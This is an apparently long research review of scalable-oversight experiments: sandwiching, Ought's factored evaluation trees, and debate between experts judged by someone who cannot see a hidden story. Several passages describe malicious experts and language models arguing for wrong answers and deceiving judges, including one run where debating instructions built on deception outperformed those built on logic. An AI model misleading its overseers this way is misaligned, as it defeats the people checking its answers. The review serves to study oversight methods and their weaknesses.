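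Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, carried out a simplified version. They used existing answer keys in place of experts, and participants could only chat with the model. One task was to answer exam questions from MMLU. This creates a skill gap, because everyone sees the same question but experts know more. The other task was to answer questions from QuALITY with a five-minute limit. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so this comes close to an information gap, in which the judge lacks material that the expert has. Participants answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

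| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Ceiling from earlier publications | 90.0% | 93.5% |

One person with the model recovered 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. The MMLU ceiling is uncertain because it is a guess at how a committee of experts would do. Four unaided people reached 66.0% on MMLU by confidence-weighted vote, slightly above the model's best score. A tree uses many workers, so the fairest comparison may be with a vote among the same number of people who each attempt the whole question, rather than with a single person.

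The results in the table exclude two people. Each task began with five participants. Without the model, one scored 84% on MMLU while the others averaged 57%, and another scored 89% on timed QuALITY while the others averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues couldn't completely rule out cheating, but their other contact with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They excluded both because sandwiching assumes that participants lack something the model can supply. They acknowledged that excluding them made it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help.

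The fast reader is a serious problem for a decomposition experiment because this person, working alone within the time limit, did better than the vote of four people with the model. If such a person were in a tree, they could answer the root question themselves, and the tree would appear to work. An experimenter who looked only at the average could miss this, since including the fast reader would raise the average floor on QuALITY only from 49% to 57%, which still leaves a large gap. The best individual's score is a better guide to what the limit itself prevents, because the average depends on which workers the experimenter happened to recruit.

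The best score among several workers may partly reflect luck. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, scores vary by about five points either way, so the best of five equally able people will typically get about 56%. A score of 89% is far above that. When the score is closer to what luck could produce, the experimenter can use half of the questions to choose the best worker and the other half to measure that worker's accuracy. With language models, a better prompt can raise the score as a more talented worker would. The same model's accuracy on QuALITY rose from 59.2% to 66.9% when Bowman and colleagues had it write out its reasoning 20 times and answer from the version that a second model rated best.

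### The follow-up on confirmation bias

People using the model might outscore the model alone without being good at judging its answers, if they give their own answer when they know it and accept the model's when they don't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this in the MMLU conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. The pattern also appeared in a second set of conversations, but not on QuALITY. This evidence is only suggestive, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations.

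Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions on medicine, law and Lojban (an artificial language) that participants would seldom know the answer to. Each question had two options, and the model's answer was right 75% of the time. In the first study, 192 people started at 55% accuracy and reached 71% after questioning the model, less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer it gave. Seeing arguments for both options didn't help overall, though it helped when the model was wrong. In the second study, 106 people saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions, searched the web for about 20 minutes per question, and finished at 73% to 74% accuracy. During the search they became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

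Another ten people searched the web without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to it at random, so its results can't establish that the AI answers lowered anyone's score. But some non-experts closed most of the supposed skill gap with a search engine and 20 minutes.

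Both studies are relevant to measuring the floor when workers judge proposed answers. A judge who knows which answer a capable model prefers may adopt it, so the experimenter should measure the floor with and without that information. The tree should also have to beat the score a judge would get by always accepting the model's answer.

Researchers now also use sandwiching with simulated people, which makes the floor harder to interpret. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had a system break the planning of a website into a tree of small choices, so that a non-expert could specify what they wanted. With GPT-5, the resulting plans satisfied 67% of the requirements on a checklist, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. In most of the experiments, however, the non-expert was a language model that was given the full target plan and told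 to act like a non-expert. Zhou and colleagues checked its behaviour against that of real users, but its limits still came from playing a role, and the comparisons didn't include the plan it would have written alone. The result is evidence that small choices draw out a user's wishes better than free conversation does, but not that the user couldn't have done the task alone.

### Why a verified gap expires

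When Pang and colleagues released QuALITY, its average text was too long for most language models to process. One of the models they tested had a limit of 4,096 tokens. Current models can process the whole story at once, so one model can use all the text a QuALITY question depends on unless the experimenter withholds some of it. On MMLU, the gap depended on what knowledge the model had. Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage of people who work with a model to shrink as models gain the knowledge that people used to contribute. A gap can also close without any improvement in ability if the questions and answers enter a model's training data or someone finds a better prompt.

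As the gap between one worker's score and the ceiling shrinks, an experiment needs more questions and eventually becomes impossible. Suppose one worker scores 50%, the ceiling is 93.5%, and the tree recovers about half of the gap by scoring 72%. By the calculation in the previous section, about 73 questions per condition would be enough to detect the tree's advantage. If better models raise the single worker's score to 85% and the tree's to 89%, the tree still recovers about half of the gap, but detecting the four-point difference takes about 1,100 questions per condition.

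The experimenter should therefore repeat the checks shortly before the experiment, using the exact model, prompt and tools the tree's workers will have, and report the date and model version with the floor. The experimenter can also write some new questions of the same kind from unpublished texts. If the model does much worse on these than on the published questions, and informed readers find both sets equally hard, it has probably seen the published ones. For human workers, the main change is that they can now consult a chatbot. Recchia and colleagues told participants in their second study not to use one and had them record their screens while they searched.

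If one worker does too well alone, the experimenter can find harder questions or give each worker less of the text. Giving each worker less text will almost always restore the gap between one worker and the group. But it does so by hiding information from workers who could otherwise have answered alone, so a task that once tested the limits of a worker's ability may end up testing only how well workers pass information to each other.

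## Exam passages and reviews that workers see only in fragments

Between late 2018 and the end of 2019, Ought ran reading experiments in which people answered questions about texts they could see only in part. The texts were passages from the SAT (the American college entrance exam), then music reviews, then film reviews. An ordinary reader can read any of these in a few minutes, so writing the answer key took no special knowledge, and most of the difficulty came from the limits on each worker. Ought never showed that the method worked reliably. The trees took too long to finish, and the reviews were awkward to use as a test.

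### SAT passages in 90-second pieces

In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week, with 7 to 10 participants each. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI) and similar organisations. In six sessions, they answered SAT reading questions through Mosaic, a web app that showed each participant one workspace at a time. A workspace held a question, the answers to any subquestions, and room to write. Until the last session, participants generally had 90 seconds per workspace. SAT passages at the time usually ran to 500 to 750 words, so someone reading at 250 words a minute could read only about 375 words in that time, even without stopping to think.

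Participants finished only a few of the questions. Each session lasted an hour, but a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when factored, about twelve times as long. Much of this overhead is hard to avoid, because every worker has to understand a question without its background and write an answer that makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the text.

Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that the sessions hadn't reached the core difficulties of factored cognition. Unfinished trees provide little evidence for or against either view because they produce no score to compare with the floor.

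The sessions changed how Ought set its limits. The ninety-second limit forced people to divide up the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought came to prefer limits on how much text a worker could read and write, for example 400 characters per workspace. A character limit lets workers think for as long as they like and restricts fast and slow readers equally, so the speed-reader who scored 89% on timed QuALITY would have had no advantage. But a worker with unlimited time and 400 characters lacks only information, so the task mainly tests how well workers pass information on.

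To speed up the trees, Ought added oracles, participants with unlimited budgets and full background information. An oracle directly answers the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. Suppose one subquestion is which of two characters speaks first. Workers could clearly find this out by dividing up the passage, so the oracle tells them, and the other participants spend their time on why the narrator's attitude changes.

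Because an oracle has read everything, its answer to a question such as whether the narrator regrets leaving home may pass on an understanding that workers could never have assembled from fragments. Someone also has to decide which subquestions are uninformative, and if decomposition would have failed on one of those, the experiment won't reveal it. Ought saw that an adversary could make this choice instead, and would win by finding a branch where decomposition fails. That design is already close to factored evaluation, which Ought adopted next.

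### A judge who can read 650 characters

In the new design, a judge who hasn't read a text chooses between two answers from experts who have. Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, demonstrated it in a 2019 talk using the Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk. The project was a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. According to one answer, the plan had fundamental problems. According to the other, it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it.

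Both sound plausible, so the judge asks for the best argument for one of them, and learns that the television show *MythBusters* built a boat from pykrete. The judge then asks how strong this argument is. Each question gets two competing answers, which lead to smaller questions, such as whether the show's makers doubted that the idea would work at full scale. The experts then offer different quotes from the article. One is about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other is about the makers building a small boat but doubting that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. A judge can choose between these quotes without knowing anything else about the project.

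By October 2019, Ought was using album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork, and the root question was what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, roughly 110 words, and ask up to six questions. One expert was honest, while a malicious expert tried to make the judge accept a wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review or misstate where a quote came from, so quotes were the only facts the judge could accept without trusting an expert. Each question started the same process again with a different judge, until some judge chose an answer without asking another question.

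This design makes an answer key easy to produce, because the honest expert's answer counts as correct. According to Stuhlmüller, the malicious expert was told to write something plausible that anyone who read the whole text would clearly see as wrong. The key is therefore only as accurate as the honest expert's reading. If the honest expert misses the reviewer's irony, a judge who spots the mistake is marked wrong. Pitchfork prints a score out of ten with each review, which an experimenter could use to check answers about the overall verdict, but not answers to the subquestions.

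The trees again became very large. If every judge asks six questions, two levels contain 42 subquestions, and a full third level would add 216. One extreme example from Ought also had 42 subquestions, though not necessarily in that arrangement. Over more than two months, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments for this tree, about 4.5 per question, and no judge chose an answer to the root question. Ought had plenty of labour at the time, with more than 60 participants working a combined total of over 150 hours a week across its experiments.

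Ought's remedy was a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on a single path down the tree and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. A tree with three full levels below the root has 258 subquestions, while a path through it has three. But the result then depends on how well the malicious expert can spot a weak point. If that expert overlooked a better opportunity elsewhere in the tree, the judge's reaching the right answer along the chosen path shows little.

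Ought also found that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question and gave the malicious expert an undeserved win. In the worst case, where every choice in the tree matters, 43 judges who are each right 95% of the time will all be right only 11% of the time. If three people made each choice by majority vote, the figure would rise to 73%, provided that their mistakes were independent. Ought began to look into this kind of voting.

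Ought had expected participants to discover good strategies for questioning the experts as they played, but many of their tactics applied only to the rules of the game or the habits of Pitchfork reviewers, which the experiments weren't meant to study. Ought decided to have its own staff develop strategies and test them in small steps. Under one proposal from this round, Factored Justification, the experts would set out a complete argument in a standard format before judging began. The film-review experiment used arguments like this, which solved the problem of unfinished trees. Using them also meant that the judges no longer had to work out what to ask, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would have found a decomposition themselves.

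### Claim trees about film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought used reviews from the website of the film critic Roger Ebert. For each review, an Ought employee read the whole text and wrote a root claim that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, such as the claim that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same person then built a claim tree of subclaims supporting the root claim, even if it was false, and quotes supporting each subclaim. A second person who had read the review added rebuttals, which could only be quotes, for example to show that a supporting quote was out of context.

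Ought prepared three versions of each argument:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim.
- At depth 1, judges saw the root claim with 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttal.
- At depth 2, some judges decided whether a subclaim followed from its quotes, and others whether the root claim would follow if all the subclaims were true.

At least four judges gave each step a probability. The tree accepted a root claim only if every step passed, which depended on two settings: a percentile of the judges' probabilities and a threshold. Suppose four judges give a step 20%, 50%, 70% and 80%, and the threshold is 50%. The step passes if the percentile is the median (60%) but fails if it is the 25th (42.5%).

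Ought built 51 trees and had enough judgments to analyse 49 of them, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments in all. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps, an average of 4.2 per tree.

Without evidence, judges did no better than chance. Their median probability was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to guess, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims. That rules out the possibility that people could tell from the wording alone. The results for all three versions were:

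| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the tree accepts. Ought cared most about precision because it wanted to avoid accepting false claims. A rule that rejected every claim would have an accuracy of 0.51.

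### Why the scores are hard to trust

Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. This can make the results look better than they are. In the depth-0 row, judges with no evidence reach perfect precision. At depth 2, Ought chose the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. In a tree with about 32 judgments, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest judgment, so the tree passed only if almost nobody rated any step below 23%. With the median and a threshold of 75% instead, precision falls to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.55.

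If Ought had fixed the settings in advance, the depth-2 result would be fairly strong evidence that judges can detect bad arguments. Chance would produce a split as favourable as 10 of 24 against 1 of 25 about once in 560 experiments, but that calculation doesn't hold when the settings were picked to make the split look good. Some signal probably remains, because with the 25th percentile, nine trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with only one tree for a true claim. An experimenter with more trees could choose the settings using half of them and report the score on the other half.

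For decomposition, the important comparison is between depth 1 and depth 2. A depth-1 judge sees the entire argument, so the difference between depth 0 and depth 1 only shows that evidence helps. Judges classified 33 of 51 claims correctly at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. If depth 1 is the floor and the experts' own verdicts are a ceiling of 100%, splitting the argument recovered about 13% of the gap.

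Even that small gain may have another cause. Judges of the top step at depth 2 could read up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges got 200 characters of quotes. Some people also judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from participants who said they had seen too much. Ought concluded that the results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. By the earlier formula, distinguishing 65% from 69% would take about 2,200 trees per condition if each condition used different reviews.

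Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and their average was above 50% for most steps, including those with false claims. Averaging more judges would therefore not have helped much, because many of them tended to believe what they read. The fitted settings avoided this problem by relying on the most sceptical judge, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

The weakest-step rule would reject a larger share of true claims as the tree grows. If steps pass independently, accepting 42% of true claims over 4.2 steps means that a sound step passes about 81% of the time. At that rate, a tree with 20 steps would accept fewer than 2% of true claims. Ought hoped eventually to show that depth-5 trees could judge more claims than depth-2 trees, but this would require either judges who make far fewer mistakes or a different rule.

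### The activists who weren't in high school

To find out what had gone wrong, Ought examined the errors under a middle setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. With this setting, the trees accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes, slightly simplified, were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotes will probably take "kids" and "brats" literally. Various remarks in the review suggest that the reviewer meant immature adults. For instance, one member of the group is a college graduate. Ought estimated that in cases like this, a reader with only the quote would consider the claim more than 60% likely, while a reader with the full text would consider it less than 10% likely.

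The quotes come from a 2013 review of *The East*. The first is part of a complaint that the film falls back on a conservative cliché about activists, and the second follows a remark that the film stops being about activism. A judge who saw both sentences in full would learn that the reviewer was scornful, which is a reason to be careful with the word "brats", but still wouldn't learn anyone's age.

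Rebutters had to correct this impression with 200 characters of quotes from a review that might be 5,000 characters long. Quoting the line about the graduate would help, but one graduate doesn't prove that the others have left school. The evidence is convincing only when someone collects several remarks and says what they have in common, but the rules didn't allow rebutters to say anything in their own words.

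The same rule protected arguments with a missing step. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims described the film's politics, its politically charged reception and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims seem to fit together, but the argument skipped from the film to its politics, and no quote from the review could state that. Of the nine false claims that the trees accepted, judges overlooked missing evidence in eight, and Ought considered the individual steps too complex, also in eight.

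Ought proposed letting rebutters make their own claims, which they would support with quotes and others could rebut. A rebutter could then claim that the activists are adults and cite three passages. A judge who could ask questions, as in the Pitchfork game, might have asked how old the activists were. These failures are therefore stronger evidence against arguments that consist of fixed quotes than against decomposition in general. Ought hadn't tried its proposals when it published the results.

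### Tone, unclear claims and who wrote them

Some true claims failed because no short quote could support them. One review describes a heroine who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a jerk in a pickup truck, and a stranger in a bar who gives away a plot twist in the book she is reading. No single sentence shows much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. Ought found that the evidence was similarly ambiguous or indirect for 6 of the 12 true claims that the trees rejected, and expected larger trees to help.

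Larger trees may not help with this paragraph. It has about 750 characters, so it would not fit within the Pitchfork judge's 650-character limit or the 200 characters of quotes allowed in the Ebert experiment. One worker who read all of it would probably notice the tone at once, while a hundred workers who each read one sentence might not. For questions about tone, an experimenter could first test how well a single reader does with a sentence, a paragraph and a page. If accuracy rises sharply with a full paragraph, an experiment with a smaller limit mainly measures the damage done by cutting up the text.

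Other errors may not have been the judges' fault. Ought decided afterwards that five of the rejected true claims were ambiguous as to their truth, and that three of the accepted false claims weren't necessarily false. The answer key was in doubt for 8 of the 21 trees that the judges got "wrong". Like other audits that start from disagreements with the key, this one could have missed further doubtful claims. Ought suggested that next time several people review each root claim before anyone builds a tree. That would have taken little work compared with collecting 32 judgments on each depth-2 tree.

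The employees who had to argue for the claims also wrote them. Ought told them to write claims that a depth-2 tree could support well, and they knew what the experiment was for. This favours claims that require little inference from the text, and Ought warned that the results may not apply to claims that require more. It was somewhat reassured by the mediocre scores, which suggest that the writers hadn't simply picked easy cases.

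More troublingly, people may argue less skilfully for claims they know to be false. Judges could then tell true claims from false ones by the quality of the writing, and the method would fail against a better liar. Taking questions from an existing collection, as later debate experiments did with QuALITY, prevents writers from choosing claims that suit the tree. An experimenter still has to check that the wrong side argues well.

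### Separating a bad task from a bad method

While the experiments were under way, Stuhlmüller wrote that they had so far been meant to get feedback on the set-up rather than data on the main question, and that scaling up any of the early versions would have been a mistake. Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool that at first supported forecasting. Almost a year later, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still listed factored cognition and factored evaluation among "yet unproven approaches".

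In 2022, Ought said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. The earlier Ebert report contained a partial answer, which was to start with something easier, such as judging arguments about arithmetic. Running this task alongside the reviews, with the same judges, limits and rules, would help show why an experiment failed. If judges also accepted bad arguments about arithmetic, ambiguous prose couldn't be the whole explanation.

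## Short stories hidden from the person who judges the answer

Four experiments published between 2022 and 2024 resembled Ought's Pitchfork game, in which a judge chooses between the answers of two experts, but had no tree. The experts read a story from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading questions, and argued for two different answers. In the first two experiments, the judge could also read the story briefly, and the arguments didn't help. In the last two, the judge never saw the story, and human judges answered correctly about ten percentage points more often after a debate than after questioning a single expert. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters compared debate with different alternatives.

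### How the judge decides without the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used this procedure:

1. The judge sees a question and two answers, one right and one wrong, and states how likely each is to be right.
2. Two debaters who have the full story each defend one answer. They write their opening statements at the same time, so neither can respond to the other yet.
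3. Each statement has up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotes. Software highlights the quotes, so the judge knows that they come from the story word for word.
4. The judge updates the probabilities, asks questions if they want to, and either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty for another round.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gives to the right answer and t is the number of times they continued the debate. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Stopping immediately at 90% scores −0.15 if the judge is right and −3.32 if they are wrong, so the score heavily penalizes confidence in a wrong answer. The penalty for continuing discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen much of the story.

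As in factored evaluation, the judge has limited access to the material and receives the evidence in pieces. But a single judge reads the whole exchange, about 1,000 words on average, whereas Ought gave each subquestion to someone who hadn't seen the rest. A hidden-story debate can therefore show that a judge can find the answer from a small selection of disputed evidence, but not that isolated workers could find it together.

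### When the judge could look at the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to write arguments for answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotes of up to 250 characters. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds to look at the story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with the quotes, or with both the quotes and the arguments. Clicking on a quote took them to its place in the story.

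Judges who had only the story answered 63% to 70% of questions correctly, depending on how Parrish and colleagues had chosen the wrong answer. Adding quotes raised this to between 72% and 74%, and adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 68% and 72%. Lack of time doesn't obviously explain the drop, since half of the judges who saw arguments finished within 57 seconds, and limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds had made little difference in a pilot. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after being misled.

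The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. It also replaced the crowdworkers with 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32, who had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. After both rounds, they were right on 72.2% of questions and wrong on 20.7%. Judges who saw the quotes without any arguments were right on 74.8% and wrong on 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant and nearly vanished when abstaining paid better.

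One question in this experiment was about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some passengers. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer accurately quoted the ship's machine, which says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quote can prove that. The judges could check by searching the story. A judge without the story would have to ask for a passage that mentions bounty hunters and, if nobody produced one, infer that none exists.

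### When the story stayed hidden

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who defends the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so judges could receive the same amount of material in both conditions. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The p-value of 0.04 is modest evidence, especially because the test treats every session as independent although some questions shared a story.

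Most judges considered the two answers about equally likely before the debates started, so 50% is a reasonable floor. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% from the debaters' ratings of the answer key. On these figures, debate recovered 0.80 of the gap between floor and ceiling, and consultancy recovered 0.56.

In debates, the opponent helped mainly by quoting evidence that a dishonest expert left out. Without an opponent, dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in about half of all consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. Judges also needed to see less of the story in debates, an average of 3.5% (about 970 characters) compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

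This advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotes it had already used, and it was bad at deceiving judges. In consultancies, they were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from model debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one rated most persuasive by another copy of the model that couldn't see the story. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Software compared each quote with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and showed the judge whether it matched.

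Twenty-one people gave 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60% on a separate set of 24 questions. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, it scored 76% after debates, 54% after consultancies, 48% without help and 92.5% with the full story. Debate therefore closed 0.62 of the gap between its scores without help and with the full story. For people, the score with the full story lies somewhere between 89% and 100%. Untimed readers had scored 89% on a less strictly filtered set. Debate then closed between 0.70 and 0.97 of the gap for people, if the 24 questions were about as hard as the 47.

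Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, because a method that worked only with unpersuasive experts would be useless for supervising capable ones. Pooling human judgments also helped, and a confidence-weighted vote among up to six people who had judged the same question was right as much as 98% of the time. A tree of isolated workers would have to compete with a vote like this, in which every judge reads the whole debate.

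### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% with quotes but no arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to five minutes | 72% (21% wrong, rest abstained) | 75% with quotes but no arguments (18% wrong) |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | 84% | 74% with one expert |
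| Khan and colleagues, human judges | None | 88% | 78% with one expert, 60% unaided |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | None | 76% | 54% with one expert, 48% unaided |

The last column contains three different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the relevant quotes. Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed experts are better than one who may be lying. Khan and colleagues asked that too, and also compared debate with no help at all. That last comparison is easy for debate to win because, as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out, an unaided judge of a hidden text has less information than one who hears a debate.

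Khan and colleagues ran a comparison close to Parrish and colleagues', with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was more accurate when debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue, because the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. So on the one question both groups tested, they found that quotes help and that adding arguments to them doesn't. The two experiments weren't identical, since Khan and colleagues' debaters chose their quotes over several rounds and the judge was a model. Still, much of the benefit of hidden-story debates may come from having two motivated readers search the story for evidence.

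The experiments also differed in other ways, and nobody has varied them all separately. Access to the story is the most plausible cause of the remaining difference. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges who can skim the story learn more from it than from the arguments, and so pay the arguments little attention. However, Parrish and colleagues' judges still missed about a quarter of the questions, so good arguments could have improved their accuracy a lot.

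The number of turns probably matters less. Counter-arguments had no effect in the two-turn experiment, and Khan and colleagues' model judges gained nothing from extending debates to six rounds. Weaker model judges became less accurate after two rounds. Michael and colleagues let debates continue for as long as the judge wanted, which may discourage lies because the opponent can always answer them. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round. But Khan and colleagues' debates had a fixed length, and letting human judges ask questions made no difference to accuracy, so debate can help without an open-ended length or questions from the judge.

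Quote checking can't explain the difference between the experiments either, because all four guaranteed that the quotes were real. Parrish and colleagues had writers select quotes by highlighting passages of the story. The guarantee matters more when the story is hidden, since a debater could otherwise invent a different plot. When Khan and colleagues removed quotes and left only arguments, accuracy fell.

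The choice of questions may have contributed. Michael et al. and Khan et al. used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, and Khan et al. also required every reader to consider the question unambiguous. Parrish et al. removed some ambiguous questions but noticed that others, such as those about a story's mood, were arguable. A debate can't reliably lead to the answer in the key if both answers are defensible.

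Better debaters also help. Human judges were less accurate when Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters. When human judges got a GPT-4-Turbo debate wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes two-thirds of the time. But weak writing probably doesn't explain the earlier failures. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments from the two-turn experiment, and the average was above 7 out of 10.

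An experiment with four conditions could settle much of this. The same group of judges would answer comparable questions with the story either hidden or available for five minutes, and with either quotes alone or quotes and arguments. If arguments helped only when the story was hidden, the difference would be due to access to the story. If arguments never helped, any benefit to the judges would come from the quotes.

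### Weaknesses of the task

QuALITY offers four answers, but these debates used two. If judges either know the answer or guess, 88% accuracy with two options means they know 76% of the answers, and 74% accuracy means they know only 48%. Having two options also makes the judge's work easier, because any proof that one answer is wrong establishes the other, which is seldom true of real questions. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues at least chose a strong wrong answer, the one that untimed readers had found most tempting.

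Most of the stories are decades old and free to download. Few human judges will have read them, but the stories are probably in language models' training data. Michael and colleagues warned that a model judge might answer from memory and ignore the debaters. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without the story, which suggests that it had memorized nothing useful, but this result doesn't apply to later models.

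One good quote may be enough to answer some questions. Michael and colleagues tried to exclude these by dropping questions that readers said needed only a sentence or two of context, and Khan and colleagues applied a similar filter. These filters are rough because QuALITY's readers often disagreed about how much context a question needs. Finding the right passage also seems to be a large part of the task, since 13 of the 16 human judges who gave Khan and colleagues feedback said they relied mostly on quotes.

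For other questions, the right answer is hard to demonstrate with quotes. Khan and colleagues thought this was true in about a quarter of the debates that human judges got wrong. In 14% of those debates, the right answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. These questions resemble the film reviews in Ought's experiment whose tone no single sentence conveyed. They are more interesting for research on decomposition because somebody has to combine the evidence, but readers are also most likely to dispute their answer key.

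The most serious weakness is that the gap between judge and expert exists only because the experimenter hides the story. GPT-4-Turbo scored 17 points higher when it read the story than when it judged a debate about it. Khan and colleagues chose to hide the text partly because debate had failed in their earlier tests without hidden information. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, GPT-4 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. A weaker judge, Claude 2, didn't benefit from debates between copies of GPT-4 either. The success on QuALITY therefore shows that debaters can pass on information to a judge who lacks it, but it is weak evidence that they can help one who has all the material and can't understand it.

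### Hidden texts in 2025 and 2026

QuALITY no longer leaves much room for a gap between models unless the story is hidden. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% with the story, already as high as the ceiling Michael and colleagues had estimated for people on a similar selection of questions. Models have improved greatly since then, and those that can read the story should now miss few questions except those with a doubtful answer key.

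Researchers have still continued to hide the stories, mainly to compare models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths debate and judge 20 QuALITY questions. More capable models were better judges, but not noticeably better debaters. Twenty questions are too few to show much about QuALITY in particular, though the pattern was similar on two of the other three datasets they tried.

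Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used stories hidden from the judge to develop debating instructions for the open-weight Qwen 2.5 models. In each round, they kept the instructions that won most often and had a model write variations on them. In one set of runs, instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate judgments on new questions. In an example run, however, instructions based on deception overtook those based on logic in the last two rounds. Reedi and colleagues warn against rewarding persuasion alone. The wrong answer in each debate was the option listed after the right one, so it may often have been less tempting than the wrong answers in earlier debate experiments.

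Other researchers have used the same setup with real-world facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters could cite reference sources and were told in their instructions that the judge might have limited access to evidence.

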